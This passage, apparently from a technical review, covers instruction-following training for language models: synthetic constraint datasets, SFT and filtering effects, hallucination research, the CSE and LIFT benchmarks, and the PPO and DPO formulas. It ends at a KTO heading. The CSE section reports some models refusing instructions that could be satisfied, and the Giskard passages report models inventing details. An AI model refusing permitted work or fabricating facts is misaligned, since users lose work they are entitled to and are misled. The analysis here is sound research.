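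FiGV, from Liang, Hou and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Grained Constraint Generation-Verification for Improved Instruction-Following*, also handles soft constraints. A judge model gives a verdict on every constraint separately, and generated programs give a second opinion on lengths, keywords and capital letters. For an answer to an instruction with m constraints, the score is

$$\text{CF}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}\left(S^{F}_{j}+S^{L}_{j}\right) & \text{if code can check constraint } j\\[4pt] S^{L}_{j} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

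where the judge's verdict Sᴸ is 0 or 1 and the programs' score Sᶠ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose FiGV has a program for the comma ban, which finds the comma in answer C, but the judge overlooks it. The comma ban then scores 0.5. With full marks for the word limit and for adding no facts, and zero for the missing warranty, answer C scores 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. Averaging gives half credit for a violation that the program has found beyond doubt.

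RECAST targets instructions with more than ten constraints. It extracts constraints from the answers in Tülu 3 Persona IF, an existing instruction-following dataset. Nine programs find measurable properties, such as the number of paragraphs, and a model proposes constraints of ten other types, such as tone. Unlike Crab, RECAST then has several models write new answers to the expanded instruction, and models vote for the best one. The resulting dataset has 30,000 examples.

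Guo and colleagues ran SFT on the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, separately with each dataset. The table shows the percentage of responses that met all their constraints, with loose scoring on IFEval. RECAST-Test is their own benchmark, with more constraints at each level.

| Training data | IFEval | FollowBench | RECAST-Test, Level 1 | RECAST-Test, Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 42.7% | 36.6% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
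| Conifer | 43.6% | 44.7% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Crab | 42.1% | 41.9% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3 Persona IF | 73.9% | 55.4% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| RECAST | 76.3% | 57.1% | 18.5% | 4.5% |

RECAST scores far higher than the three older datasets, but so does the dataset it started from. RECAST's pipeline improved on that dataset by only 2.4 points on IFEval and 1.7 on FollowBench. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the IFEval score fell slightly, from 73.9% to 73.4%. The apparently larger advantage at Level 4 rests on very few correct answers. Scores there are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 instructions per level, so 4.5% would be nine correct answers and 2.0% would be four.

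However, SFT on RECAST led to lower average accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning than SFT on Tülu 3 Persona IF, by 1.6 points for the Llama model and 2.6 points for the Qwen model.

### What the SFT loss cannot convey

SFT adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π to reduce the following loss, where D is the set of examples, x an instruction, y its answer and yₜ the answer's token at position t:

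$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. In answer A, the word after "28 litres" is "and". If the model gives "and" a probability of 0.5, its term is 0.69, and raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the term to 0.11.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the other candidates at this point, a comma, which would break the comma ban, and the word "while", which would not. SFT pushes both down by the same amount, because the size of the push depends only on the probability the model gave each one. The data contains only compliant answers, so nothing in it marks the comma as the worse choice.

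The loss also weights every token equally, regardless of which constraint it helps meet. The words "laptop sleeve" help meet the requirement to include all five facts, while "This" doesn't help meet any particular constraint. No specific token corresponds to the comma ban, because the answer meets it by leaving commas out. A model can learn how constraints relate to tokens only from many examples with different constraints.

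SFT also rewards answers that would have complied even if the model had ignored the constraint. Answer A has 21 words, and a model that tends to write short descriptions would stay under 50 words even if it ignored the limit, so the example teaches it little about limits. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.001 whether or not the instruction contains the limit, and training raises both probabilities to 0.01. The loss falls by log 10, or about 2.3, but the limit still has no effect on what the model writes. The model may then write another 21-word description when the shop asks for 200 words.

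Varied data reduces this problem. If the same request appears once with a limit of 50 words and once with a minimum of 200, a model that ignores length constraints cannot fit both answers well. Pipelines that produce several versions of each seed task therefore have an advantage over those that produce one, provided the constraints require different answers.

### How filtering removes hard cases

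A strict filter keeps an example only if the answer meets every constraint. If an answer meets each of k constraints independently with probability s, it passes with probability sᵏ. When s = 90%, about 35% of answers to ten-constraint instructions pass, compared with 81% for two-constraint instructions. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of both, ten-constraint instructions make up only about 30% of the examples left after filtering.

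The filter also removes more examples of the constraints that the model often fails to meet. If the model meets one constraint 30% of the time and another 90% of the time, examples of the first are kept a third as often, so the model gets the least training on the constraints it most needs to learn.

Generating more answers helps with moderately hard instructions. With eight independent attempts at the ten-constraint instruction, the chance of at least one perfect answer is 97%. But if the model meets one of the ten constraints only 1% of the time, that chance falls to about 3%. A stronger model can write the answers instead, although the data will then contain few correct examples of the constraints that the stronger model rarely meets.

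Relaxing the filter keeps more hard cases but lets in worse answers. Dong, Lu and colleagues measured a related trade-off in AutoIF, where several programs check the same constraint. As they raised the share of programs that had to accept an answer, the trained model improved until the share reached 80% and then got worse, because too few examples were left. FiGV keeps the highest-scoring answer to each instruction if its score exceeds a threshold. RECAST relaxes the filter further by voting for the best available answer, so a very hard instruction can stay in the dataset with an answer that breaks some of its constraints.

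### How much SFT on synthetic examples helps

Despite these weaknesses, SFT on synthetic data can produce large gains. Liang and colleagues trained GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on ordinary chat data and on several versions of the FiGV data. The table gives all-constraints rates, with strict scoring on IFEval.

| Training data | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat data | 41.3% | 43.5% |
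| FiGV, answers unchecked | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| FiGV, one verdict on the whole answer | 63.6% | 57.5% |
| FiGV, one verdict per constraint | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| FiGV, one verdict per constraint plus programs | 67.1% | 58.5% |

Checking each constraint separately and adding programs both helped, but training on unchecked answers already gave 21 of the 26 points gained on IFEval. More data or a better teacher probably don't explain this, because the chat data was the same size and a strong model, GLM-4-0520, had rewritten its answers. The chat data mostly lacked instructions with several constraints. Training on only 3,500 examples, an eighth of the FiGV data, gave 60.5% on IFEval.

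AutoIF's SFT results were much weaker when an open model generated the data. Qwen2-7B scored 37.7% on IFEval with strict scoring before training, and 40.7% after SFT on AutoIF examples generated by Qwen2-72B. Training on the FiGV data raised the same base model's score to 64.9%. FiGV used nearly three times as many examples, with an average of 4.8 constraints each, while AutoIF focused on single constraints. Different models also generated the two datasets, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

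The choice of that model made a big difference in AutoIF. With loose scoring, SFT on examples from Qwen2-72B raised Qwen2-7B's score by 0.9 points, while SFT on examples from GPT-4 raised it by 9.3. Part of this gap may be due to quantity, since GPT-4 produced 25,000 usable examples and Qwen2-72B produced 10,000. In FiGV, by contrast, replacing GLM-4-0520 with GPT-4o added no more than a point on IFEval.

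The gains are smaller when compared with the versions that the models' developers trained to follow instructions. On IFEval, FiGV's SFT beat the developers' version of Qwen2-7B by 14 points, but trailed the developers' version of GLM-4-9B by 2.6 points and roughly matched that of Llama-3-70B. SFT on a few tens of thousands of synthetic examples can therefore bring a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions close to a well-resourced developer's version. When Liang and colleagues continued training GLM-4-9B on preference pairs made from its own answers, its IFEval score rose from 67.1% to 73.9%, ahead of the developers' version.

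## How fine-grained constraints lead to invented content and brittle performance

The training studies above measure their gains mostly with IFEval, whose programs don't check whether an answer is true. A model can do well on such a test and still make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. Its performance can also be brittle. The model may fail when an instruction has eight constraints instead of three, or when a familiar constraint is worded differently.

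### Invention and omission

In the backpack example, the claim in answer B that the bag is waterproof is a hallucination, but the missing warranty in answer C is only an omission. Tight length limits often cause omissions, since all five facts can't fit into six words. But an omission can also make a true statement false. If the warranty covers only the zips and the model drops "on the zips" to save words, the description wrongly implies that the whole bag is covered.

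The shop needs both of its content constraints because a check for one problem can miss the other. A judge that only checks whether the source supports each sentence gives full marks to "This backpack holds 28 litres", even though it omits four of the five facts. Answer B gets full marks if the judge only checks that all five facts are present.

Constraints can lead a model to invent content in three ways. The model may learn in training to make claims it has no basis for. An instruction may require more content than the source supplies, or leave too little room to correct or qualify a claim. Or the constraints may contradict one another, so that no honest answer meets them all.

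### Training that encourages invention

Suppose a pipeline turns "Describe this town" into a request for a description with three dates and two population figures, and a strong model writes the answer. The smaller model being trained may not have learned any of these numbers before. SFT still raises their probability, and the smaller model may learn to produce a plausible number whenever a constraint requires one.

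Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the general form of this worry on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They collected 170 of the model's answers to each factual question and labelled a fact unknown if every answer was wrong. They then trained copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested the copies on other questions that had to be answered from memory, and used the loss of accuracy as a proxy for hallucination.

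The damage depended on how long training lasted. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best development-set performance, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything and the unknown facts did harm. A copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes, and its accuracy on the questions that the original model had answered most reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

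Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results with a linear fit, where |D| is the number of training examples and N counts the known or unknown ones that the model has learned:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

If half of the examples are unknown, the formula gives about 41% when the model has learned only the known half and about 36% once it has learned the unknown half too.

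*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings from other research that could explain the loss. When a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to give that fact's answer even in unrelated contexts. Models also respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in unfamiliar training examples.

These experiments used short factual questions, not instructions with constraints. Developers who run SFT for only a few passes are closer to the early-stopping setup, where unknown facts did little harm. They can also filter out facts the model doesn't know. The backpack instruction supplies every fact the answer needs, so the main danger there is a training answer like B, which adds an unsupported fact.

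Training on ordinary instruction data can also make a model less likely to keep to a source. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from passages and to summarise articles. The prompts included an instruction not to add new information, which is equivalent to the shop's fourth constraint. They then trained the model further on about 257,000 general instructions and measured how well the source supported its answers.

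On summaries and full-sentence answers, this faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.55, while GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed general instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Overlap with the reference answers fell only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32, so a developer who watched only the GPT-4 rating and the overlap score would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

The likely cause is that Wu and colleagues had removed every general instruction that came with source material, so the second round of training gave the model no practice at keeping to a source. Synthetic constraint data that includes sources might not have this effect. As a remedy, they sampled several answers per prompt, scored each for instruction following and faithfulness, and trained on the best. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness was up to 18.8% higher than with a simple mixture of the two kinds of data, and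 instruction following stayed about the same. These results are for LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and the size of the effect may be different in current models.

### Too much to write, or too little room

Answer A covers all five backpack facts in 21 words. If the shop asks for 200 words, the model must write another 179 with no facts left to report. It can repeat itself, add generalities such as "a bag for everyday life", or invent features. The first two options are honest but dull, so a model that has learned to write lively descriptions will tend to invent features.

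The experiment by Wu and colleagues offers indirect evidence for this. Faithfulness fell even when the model's answer was the same length as the reference or shorter, and it fell further when the answer was over 100 tokens longer. But the experiment did not require the model to write answers of those lengths. A direct test would keep the source fixed and raise the required length.

Asking for very short answers can also increase hallucination. Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, built a benchmark called Phare to measure hallucination and other faults. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, reports that leading models from eight laboratories gave authoritative-sounding answers with fabricated details, particularly when a prompt involved misinformation. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the tested models less reliable.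 In a passage quoted by DIGIT, Giskard reports that "hallucination resistance" dropped by 20% in the worst case.

ITdaily's *Short answers increase risk of AI hallucinations* reports Giskard's explanation that refuting a false claim often takes more words than accepting it. Suppose a customer asks for a one-sentence answer on how to clean the backpack's waterproof lining, but the product information lists no such lining. A model that accepts the premise can describe the cleaning in one sentence, while a model that corrects it has to say that the lining isn't listed and may also add some general advice.

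However, a short limit usually leaves room to correct a false assumption. For example, "The product information doesn't mention a waterproof lining" is one sentence. Asking for brevity seems to make models less likely to object even when they have room, so a developer who needs short answers could state that correcting false assumptions takes priority over answering the question. Giskard's tests covered models from early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed.

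### Constraints that no answer can meet

If the shop wants seven product features, all taken from the list of five facts, the model can't honestly comply, as it could with the 200-word description, and should point out the conflict. Synthesis pipelines usually discard such instructions, which keeps bad answers out of the data but also removes any chance for the model to learn to point out these conflicts.

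*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) contains the most detailed test of impossible instructions. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), includes 444 instructions that provably have no valid answer, such as one that bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". All 15 models therefore failed at least one check on every one of these instructions.

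When two constraints conflicted, models usually broke the same one. When a required word contained a banned letter, they included the word in 73% to 100% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement to include numbers, they followed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and almost never included the numbers. Adding two to six compatible constraints didn't change which constraint they usually followed in the letter conflict.

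These patterns don't predict whether the model would follow the shop's ban on extra facts. In the letter example, the demand to include something took priority over a ban, which suggests that the model would invent two features. In the digit example, the ban took priority, which suggests that it would list only five. Each direct contradiction also appeared in only about three versions, so small changes could alter the result.

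Vasileva reports "zero hallucinated compliance" on the impossible instructions. But her programs only check whether an answer meets the constraints, not whether the model claimed to have met them or made up facts. The benchmark also excludes constraints on factual accuracy, because no program could check them reliably. It shows which constraints models give up, but not how often an impossible instruction leads models to invent content.

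Models also err by refusing instructions that can be satisfied. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on solvable instructions were refusals, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and fewer than 1% for the Llama models and Grok 4.1. Vasileva takes the GPT-5.5 figure as a sign that stronger models are better at telling impossible instructions from difficult ones.

### The arithmetic of combined constraints

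If the four backpack constraints are each met 90% of the time and fail independently, the chance of meeting all four is about 66%, because the probabilities multiply as they did for the strict filter described earlier. If the failures are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 60%, when no answer fails more than one constraint, to 90%, when the same answers fail all four.

The more constraints an instruction contains, the more reliably a model must follow each one to satisfy them all. For a 90% chance of meeting eight equally difficult constraints, the model must meet each one 98.7% of the time, if failures are independent. This is true even if adding constraints doesn't make the others harder to follow.

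### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

CSE measures how both rates change as constraints accumulate. Its 36 types of hard constraint fall into eight groups and range from banned words and paragraph counts to logic puzzles and sentence lengths that read the same in both directions. Each instruction gives a topic, such as renewable energy, and 1 to 12 constraints. A compatibility check rejects combinations with known conflicts, and programs score the answers. Vasileva ran 4,527 instructions on 15 models and made 369,753 constraint checks.

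The average per-constraint rate at k constraints closely follows this formula:

$$\text{per-constraint rate}\approx 72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Vasileva fitted a formula to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for 9 to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Each added constraint lowers the rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met about 41% of them but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of answers. With 12, they satisfied all of them in 1.4% of answers.

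The models differ widely, which the average does not show. The middle columns of the table give per-constraint rates, and the last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which the all-constraints rate was below 50%.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
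| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

Vasileva concludes that reliable performance breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but that range fits only the two strongest models. Of the 15 models, 12 fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Many of the constraints are also more unusual than those in ordinary requests, so a request with six normal requirements should get better results.

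Success rates fell much more for some constraints than for others. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint, and 90% of the time on average across all tests. For a sentence acrostic, where the first letters of the sentences spell a word, the figures were 99% and 50%. Success rates for constraints on the text's structure fell from their initial level about twice as fast as those for constraints on words and letters.

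Vasileva's explanation is that models struggle most with constraints they have to track throughout the answer, such as never using the same word twice. This pattern is only a correlation, and avoiding a letter doesn't fit it. That constraint also applies to every word, yet models kept 95% of their initial success rate on it when given eight or more constraints.

The choice of constraints therefore matters, although Vasileva claims that no selection can reduce the collapse. Her evidence rules out pairs of constraints that help each other, but developers can still replace a constraint that models easily break with one they follow more reliably. For example, the shop can ask for at most 50 words instead of exactly 50.

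### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that the collapse comes from independent failures accumulating, not from constraints interfering with one another. For 601 pairs of constraints, she measured the correlation between failures, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always fail together. The average was 0.067, and the highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature, such as an acrostic and a sentence count.

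If models satisfied each constraint at k = 8 at the average rate of 40.7%, and failures were independent, they would satisfy all eight in about 0.08% of answers (0.407⁸). The actual figure is 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Differences between models explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5's rate of 80.2% gives a 17% chance of meeting all eight constraints, while the chance for most other models is near zero. Calculating this figure for each of the 15 models and then averaging gives about 1.5%.

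Differences in difficulty between constraints don't easily explain the rest. When an instruction draws its constraints evenly from a pool, these differences lower the expected rate of satisfying all of them. For example, four constraints with success rates of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% average 50%. Two constraints with a 50% rate would both succeed 25% of the time, but the average over all six pairs from this set is only about 20%. Differences in difficulty could raise the rate if the compatibility check tended to leave easy constraints together, which is possible because the check rejects about 82% of eight-constraint combinations.

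Small correlations matter more than they seem to. Suppose every pair has the same correlation ρ because some answers are better than others across the board. If p is the per-constraint rate, a standard model of this situation (the beta-binomial) gives the chance of meeting all k constraints as

$$P(\text{all})=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{p(1-\rho)+i\rho}{1-\rho+i\rho}$$

With p = 0.407, k = 8 and ρ = 0.067, the result is 0.48%, six times the figure for independent failures. Repeating the calculation with each model's own rate and averaging the results gives about 2.7%, so model differences and the measured correlations together account for roughly half of the 5.7%.

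Failures that affect the whole answer probably explain much of the remainder. CSE requires models to put the final text between answer tags and scores only that text. If the tags are missing, it scores the entire response, which may include pages of reasoning that break nearly every constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. Gemini's correctly tagged answers tended to meet every constraint. If each of its eight-constraint answers had met either all the constraints or none, Gemini alone would add two points to the 15-model average. Refusals have a similar effect, since they fail most constraints at once.

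The clustering also appears in models that used the tags reliably. When given five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of them on average. If it met each constraint independently, it would have met all five about 33% of the time. It actually did so at least 50% of the time, since its rate of meeting every constraint first fell below 50% at six constraints.

Vasileva also compared the results with predictions that assume models satisfy each constraint independently. Models did about 4 points better than predicted at eight constraints and only 1 point better at 12, so she concludes that they approach independence as constraints are added. But they also did 26 points better than predicted at one constraint, where no interaction is possible. The predictions seem to use each constraint's average success rate across all instruction lengths, which would be too low for short instructions and too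 high for long ones. If so, the small gap at 12 constraints may be a result of how the predictions were calculated.

A more basic objection to Vasileva's conclusion is that each constraint becomes harder to meet when others are added. GPT-5.5 met a single constraint 98.4% of the time. If it had kept that rate with eight constraints and failures were independent, 88% of its answers would have met all eight. At its actual rate of 80.2% per constraint, the same calculation gives 17%, so most of the predicted loss comes from the added difficulty. Her correlations measure whether two constraints fail in the same answers, so they can't detect a difficulty that affects all constraints evenly.

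This burden may come partly from the task itself, which is harder because a 50-word text with eight constraints leaves few valid answers. Some of the longest instructions may be impossible to satisfy, since the compatibility check looks for known conflicts but doesn't produce a valid answer. Vasileva's practical advice still holds, because raising the success rate on individual constraints helps regardless of how their failures are related.

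### Output limits, retries and planning

Some of CSE's scores partly reflect how many tokens models had for reasoning. Most models could produce up to 4,096 tokens, but Claude 4.7 Opus could produce 16,384. With the smaller limit, it would have ranked tenth instead of second. DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved with a higher limit, first falling below 50% at five constraints instead of three. The table above is therefore a poor guide to which models follow constraints best.

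Vasileva tested three ways to improve results, each on three models. The first, a prompt telling the model to plan before writing, had no consistent effect beyond that of the larger token limit. The second, having the model check and revise its own answer, raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The third was to generate five answers and count a success if any of them met every constraint. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, whereas the retry formula given earlier, which assumes independent attempts, predicted 51 to 54. The five answers nearly always differed, but they tended to fail on the same instructions. Retries therefore helped mainly with instructions that a model already got right some of the time.

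### Constraints on one part of a document

In CSE, most constraints apply to the whole answer. A long document more often has separate requirements for each part, such as a table in one section and German text in another. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 784 tasks to test this. In eight of its ten sets of tasks, the model gets a topic and an outline, and each constraint applies only to a named section. The other two sets, included for comparison, have no outline, so every constraint applies to the whole response. Programs check features such as word use and capital letters, while a judge model checks whether the section covers the requested content.

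The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for short documents with the fewest and the most constraints, and for tasks where constraints apply to the whole response. The last column gives the average change in a section's score for each step up the benchmark's four levels of constraint density, when other sections gained constraints but the section's own number stayed the same.

| Model | Fewest constraints | Most constraints | Whole-response constraints | Effect of load elsewhere |
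|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.66 | −0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | −0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 | −4.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.71 | −5.5% |

Constraints elsewhere in the document barely hurt the strongest models' performance but made small models steadily worse. Splitting requirements across sections therefore seems to work well for frontier models, even when the total is large. The results also suggest that some models' low CSE scores don't carry over to ordinary documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12% of constraints in CSE's eight-constraint instructions but averaged 0.94 on LIFT's outlined documents, which often have far more constraints.

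Frontier models did much worse on tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole response, even though these tasks had fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models shown still scored significantly lower without an outline. One reason may be that a single slip anywhere in the text can break a constraint on the whole response. Conflicts between constraints could also contribute, because they have more chances to occur when all the constraints apply to the same text, and the pipeline doesn't check for them. One published example asks for a section in German that uses the English word "tournament" at least three times.

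LIFT's scores are averages, so a high score doesn't mean the whole document is right. If a model met each of a document's 30 constraints 93% of the time, and failures were independent, only 11% of documents would meet all 30.

The judge is also lenient. In a sample of 305 verdicts, it accepted 45 of the 78 violations that people found. It did even worse when given the whole document instead of the relevant section. It also has no source to check facts against. If a task asks for the origins of the Ice Hockey World Championships, "tracing back to its first official tournament", a confident answer with the wrong year could pass. A model could therefore score high on LIFT while inventing the kind of content that Giskard found.

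### Changes in wording and order

A model that understands a constraint should follow any reasonable wording of it. Neither CSE nor LIFT tests this. CSE has one fixed sentence for each constraint type and changes only details such as the banned letter. LIFT's software can use a model to rephrase the constraints, but Goldstein and colleagues left this option off in every published set.

Automatic rewording can change a task's requirements. When Goldstein and colleagues had a model rewrite the opening of a task as a natural request, the model sometimes followed the constraints instead of restating them. For example, it wrote the request in capital letters instead of specifying that the document should be in capital letters. A benchmark built this way would need a check that each new version keeps the original requirements.

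Indirect evidence suggests that the wording of a prompt affects performance. In the MulDimIF study, Ye and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B did better on listed constraints than on constraints in running text. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) includes sensitivity to the prompt among the weaknesses found across 17 models. The Decoder reports that many models hallucinated more on the same benchmark when users sounded overly confident.

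The evidence on whether the order of constraints matters is mixed. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every instruction and found that a constraint's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models met it. She also cites earlier research in which order changed performance by up to 25%. Both results could be right. For example, if models do better when a hard constraint comes before an easy one, the effect depends on the constraints' relative order, and a test of each constraint's position could miss it.

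A useful rewording test would give a model the same constraint in several wordings and count a success only if the model followed all of them. As with combined constraints, a model that follows each of three wordings 90% of the time might follow all three for anywhere between 70% and 90% of constraints, and a test with a single wording can't show where in that range it falls.

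## How PPO, DPO and KTO learn from constraint feedback

PPO, DPO and KTO, unlike SFT, also learn from bad answers. In PPO, the model writes new answers during training and gets a score for each one. DPO uses pairs of answers in which one is better, and KTO uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. All three limit how far the policy (the model in training) drifts from the reference policy.

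### PPO

PPO needs a set of instructions and a numerical reward r(x, y) for each answer y to an instruction x. If the reward is the share of constraints met, answer A from the backpack example scores 1, answer B (with "waterproof") scores 0.75 and answer C scores 0.5.

The reward can also come from human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A reward model then learned to score the better answer y⁺ of each pair above the worse answer y⁻, by minimising

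$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

PPO then looks for the policy π_θ that maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell(x,y)\big],\qquad \ell(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

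where D is the set of instructions, the policy itself writes each answer y, and π_ref is the reference policy. The log-ratio ℓ is positive when training has made an answer more likely. Its average is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets the price of this drift. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of instructions.
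2. The reward model or the verifiers score each answer. In the setup of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the last token receives the whole reward, while every token pays its own share of the drift penalty.
3. A second network, the value model V, estimates from the text so far how much reward is still to come. Subtracting this estimate from the reward that actually followed gives the advantage Âₜ, which shows whether the answer turned out better or worse than expected at token t.
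4. The policy trains on these answers for several passes, the value model learns to predict the rewards more accurately, and the next round starts with new answers.

Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.9 when the policy starts answer B, and lowers this to 0.75 after "waterproof". Without the drift penalty, the advantage is 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15 for "This" and "waterproof", and zero for every later token. PPO therefore penalizes "This" as well as the mistaken word, "waterproof", but none of the words after it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also use a version of the advantage calculation that puts more of the penalty on the token where the estimate drops.

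The policy changes while it trains on these answers, so the advantages gradually go out of date. PPO limits the damage by clipping:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the answers, ρₜ is the factor by which the token's probability has changed since then, and ε is often 0.2. If "waterproof" had a probability of 0.10 and training lowers it to 0.08, ρₜ reaches 0.8, and lowering the probability further doesn't improve the objective in this round. If the probability rises to 0.15, the clipping doesn't apply and the objective still pushes it back down. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best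 result got 1. They measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in one round, but small changes can add up over many rounds. The KL penalty discourages this total drift from the reference policy.

InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. But GPT-3 had no instruction training, so this gain combines the effects of SFT and PPO.

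### DPO

DPO trains on preference pairs and needs no separate reward model or new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the same drift-penalised objective that PPO maximises.

For any reward r, the best policy for that objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

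Substituting this into the objective for one instruction gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which is largest when the policy equals π*, because a KL divergence can't be negative. With β = 0.1, the difference of 0.25 between the rewards of answers A and B multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^2.5, or about 12. If the reward is 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000.

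The normalising term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It sums over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same instruction x, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. (If the answers belonged to different instructions, two different Z terms would remain.) With the log-ratio ℓ from PPO's objective, the loss for one pair is

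$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(x,y^+)-\beta\,\ell(x,y^-)\big)$$

The quantity βℓ(x, y) is the implied reward. Each update changes the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(x,y^-)-\beta\,\ell(x,y^+)\big)\;\nabla_\theta\big[\ell(x,y^+)-\ell(x,y^-)\big]$$

The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of the bracket pushes the good answer's log-probability up and the bad one's down, with equal weight. The factor in front of the bracket is large when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as they rank it correctly by a wider margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor.

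DPO's loss does not account for how much better the preferred answer is, so a pair counts the same whether the rejected answer breaks one constraint or six. If the same answer in a pair is always labeled as preferred, widening the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards always lowers the loss, although the reduction becomes very small.

### KTO

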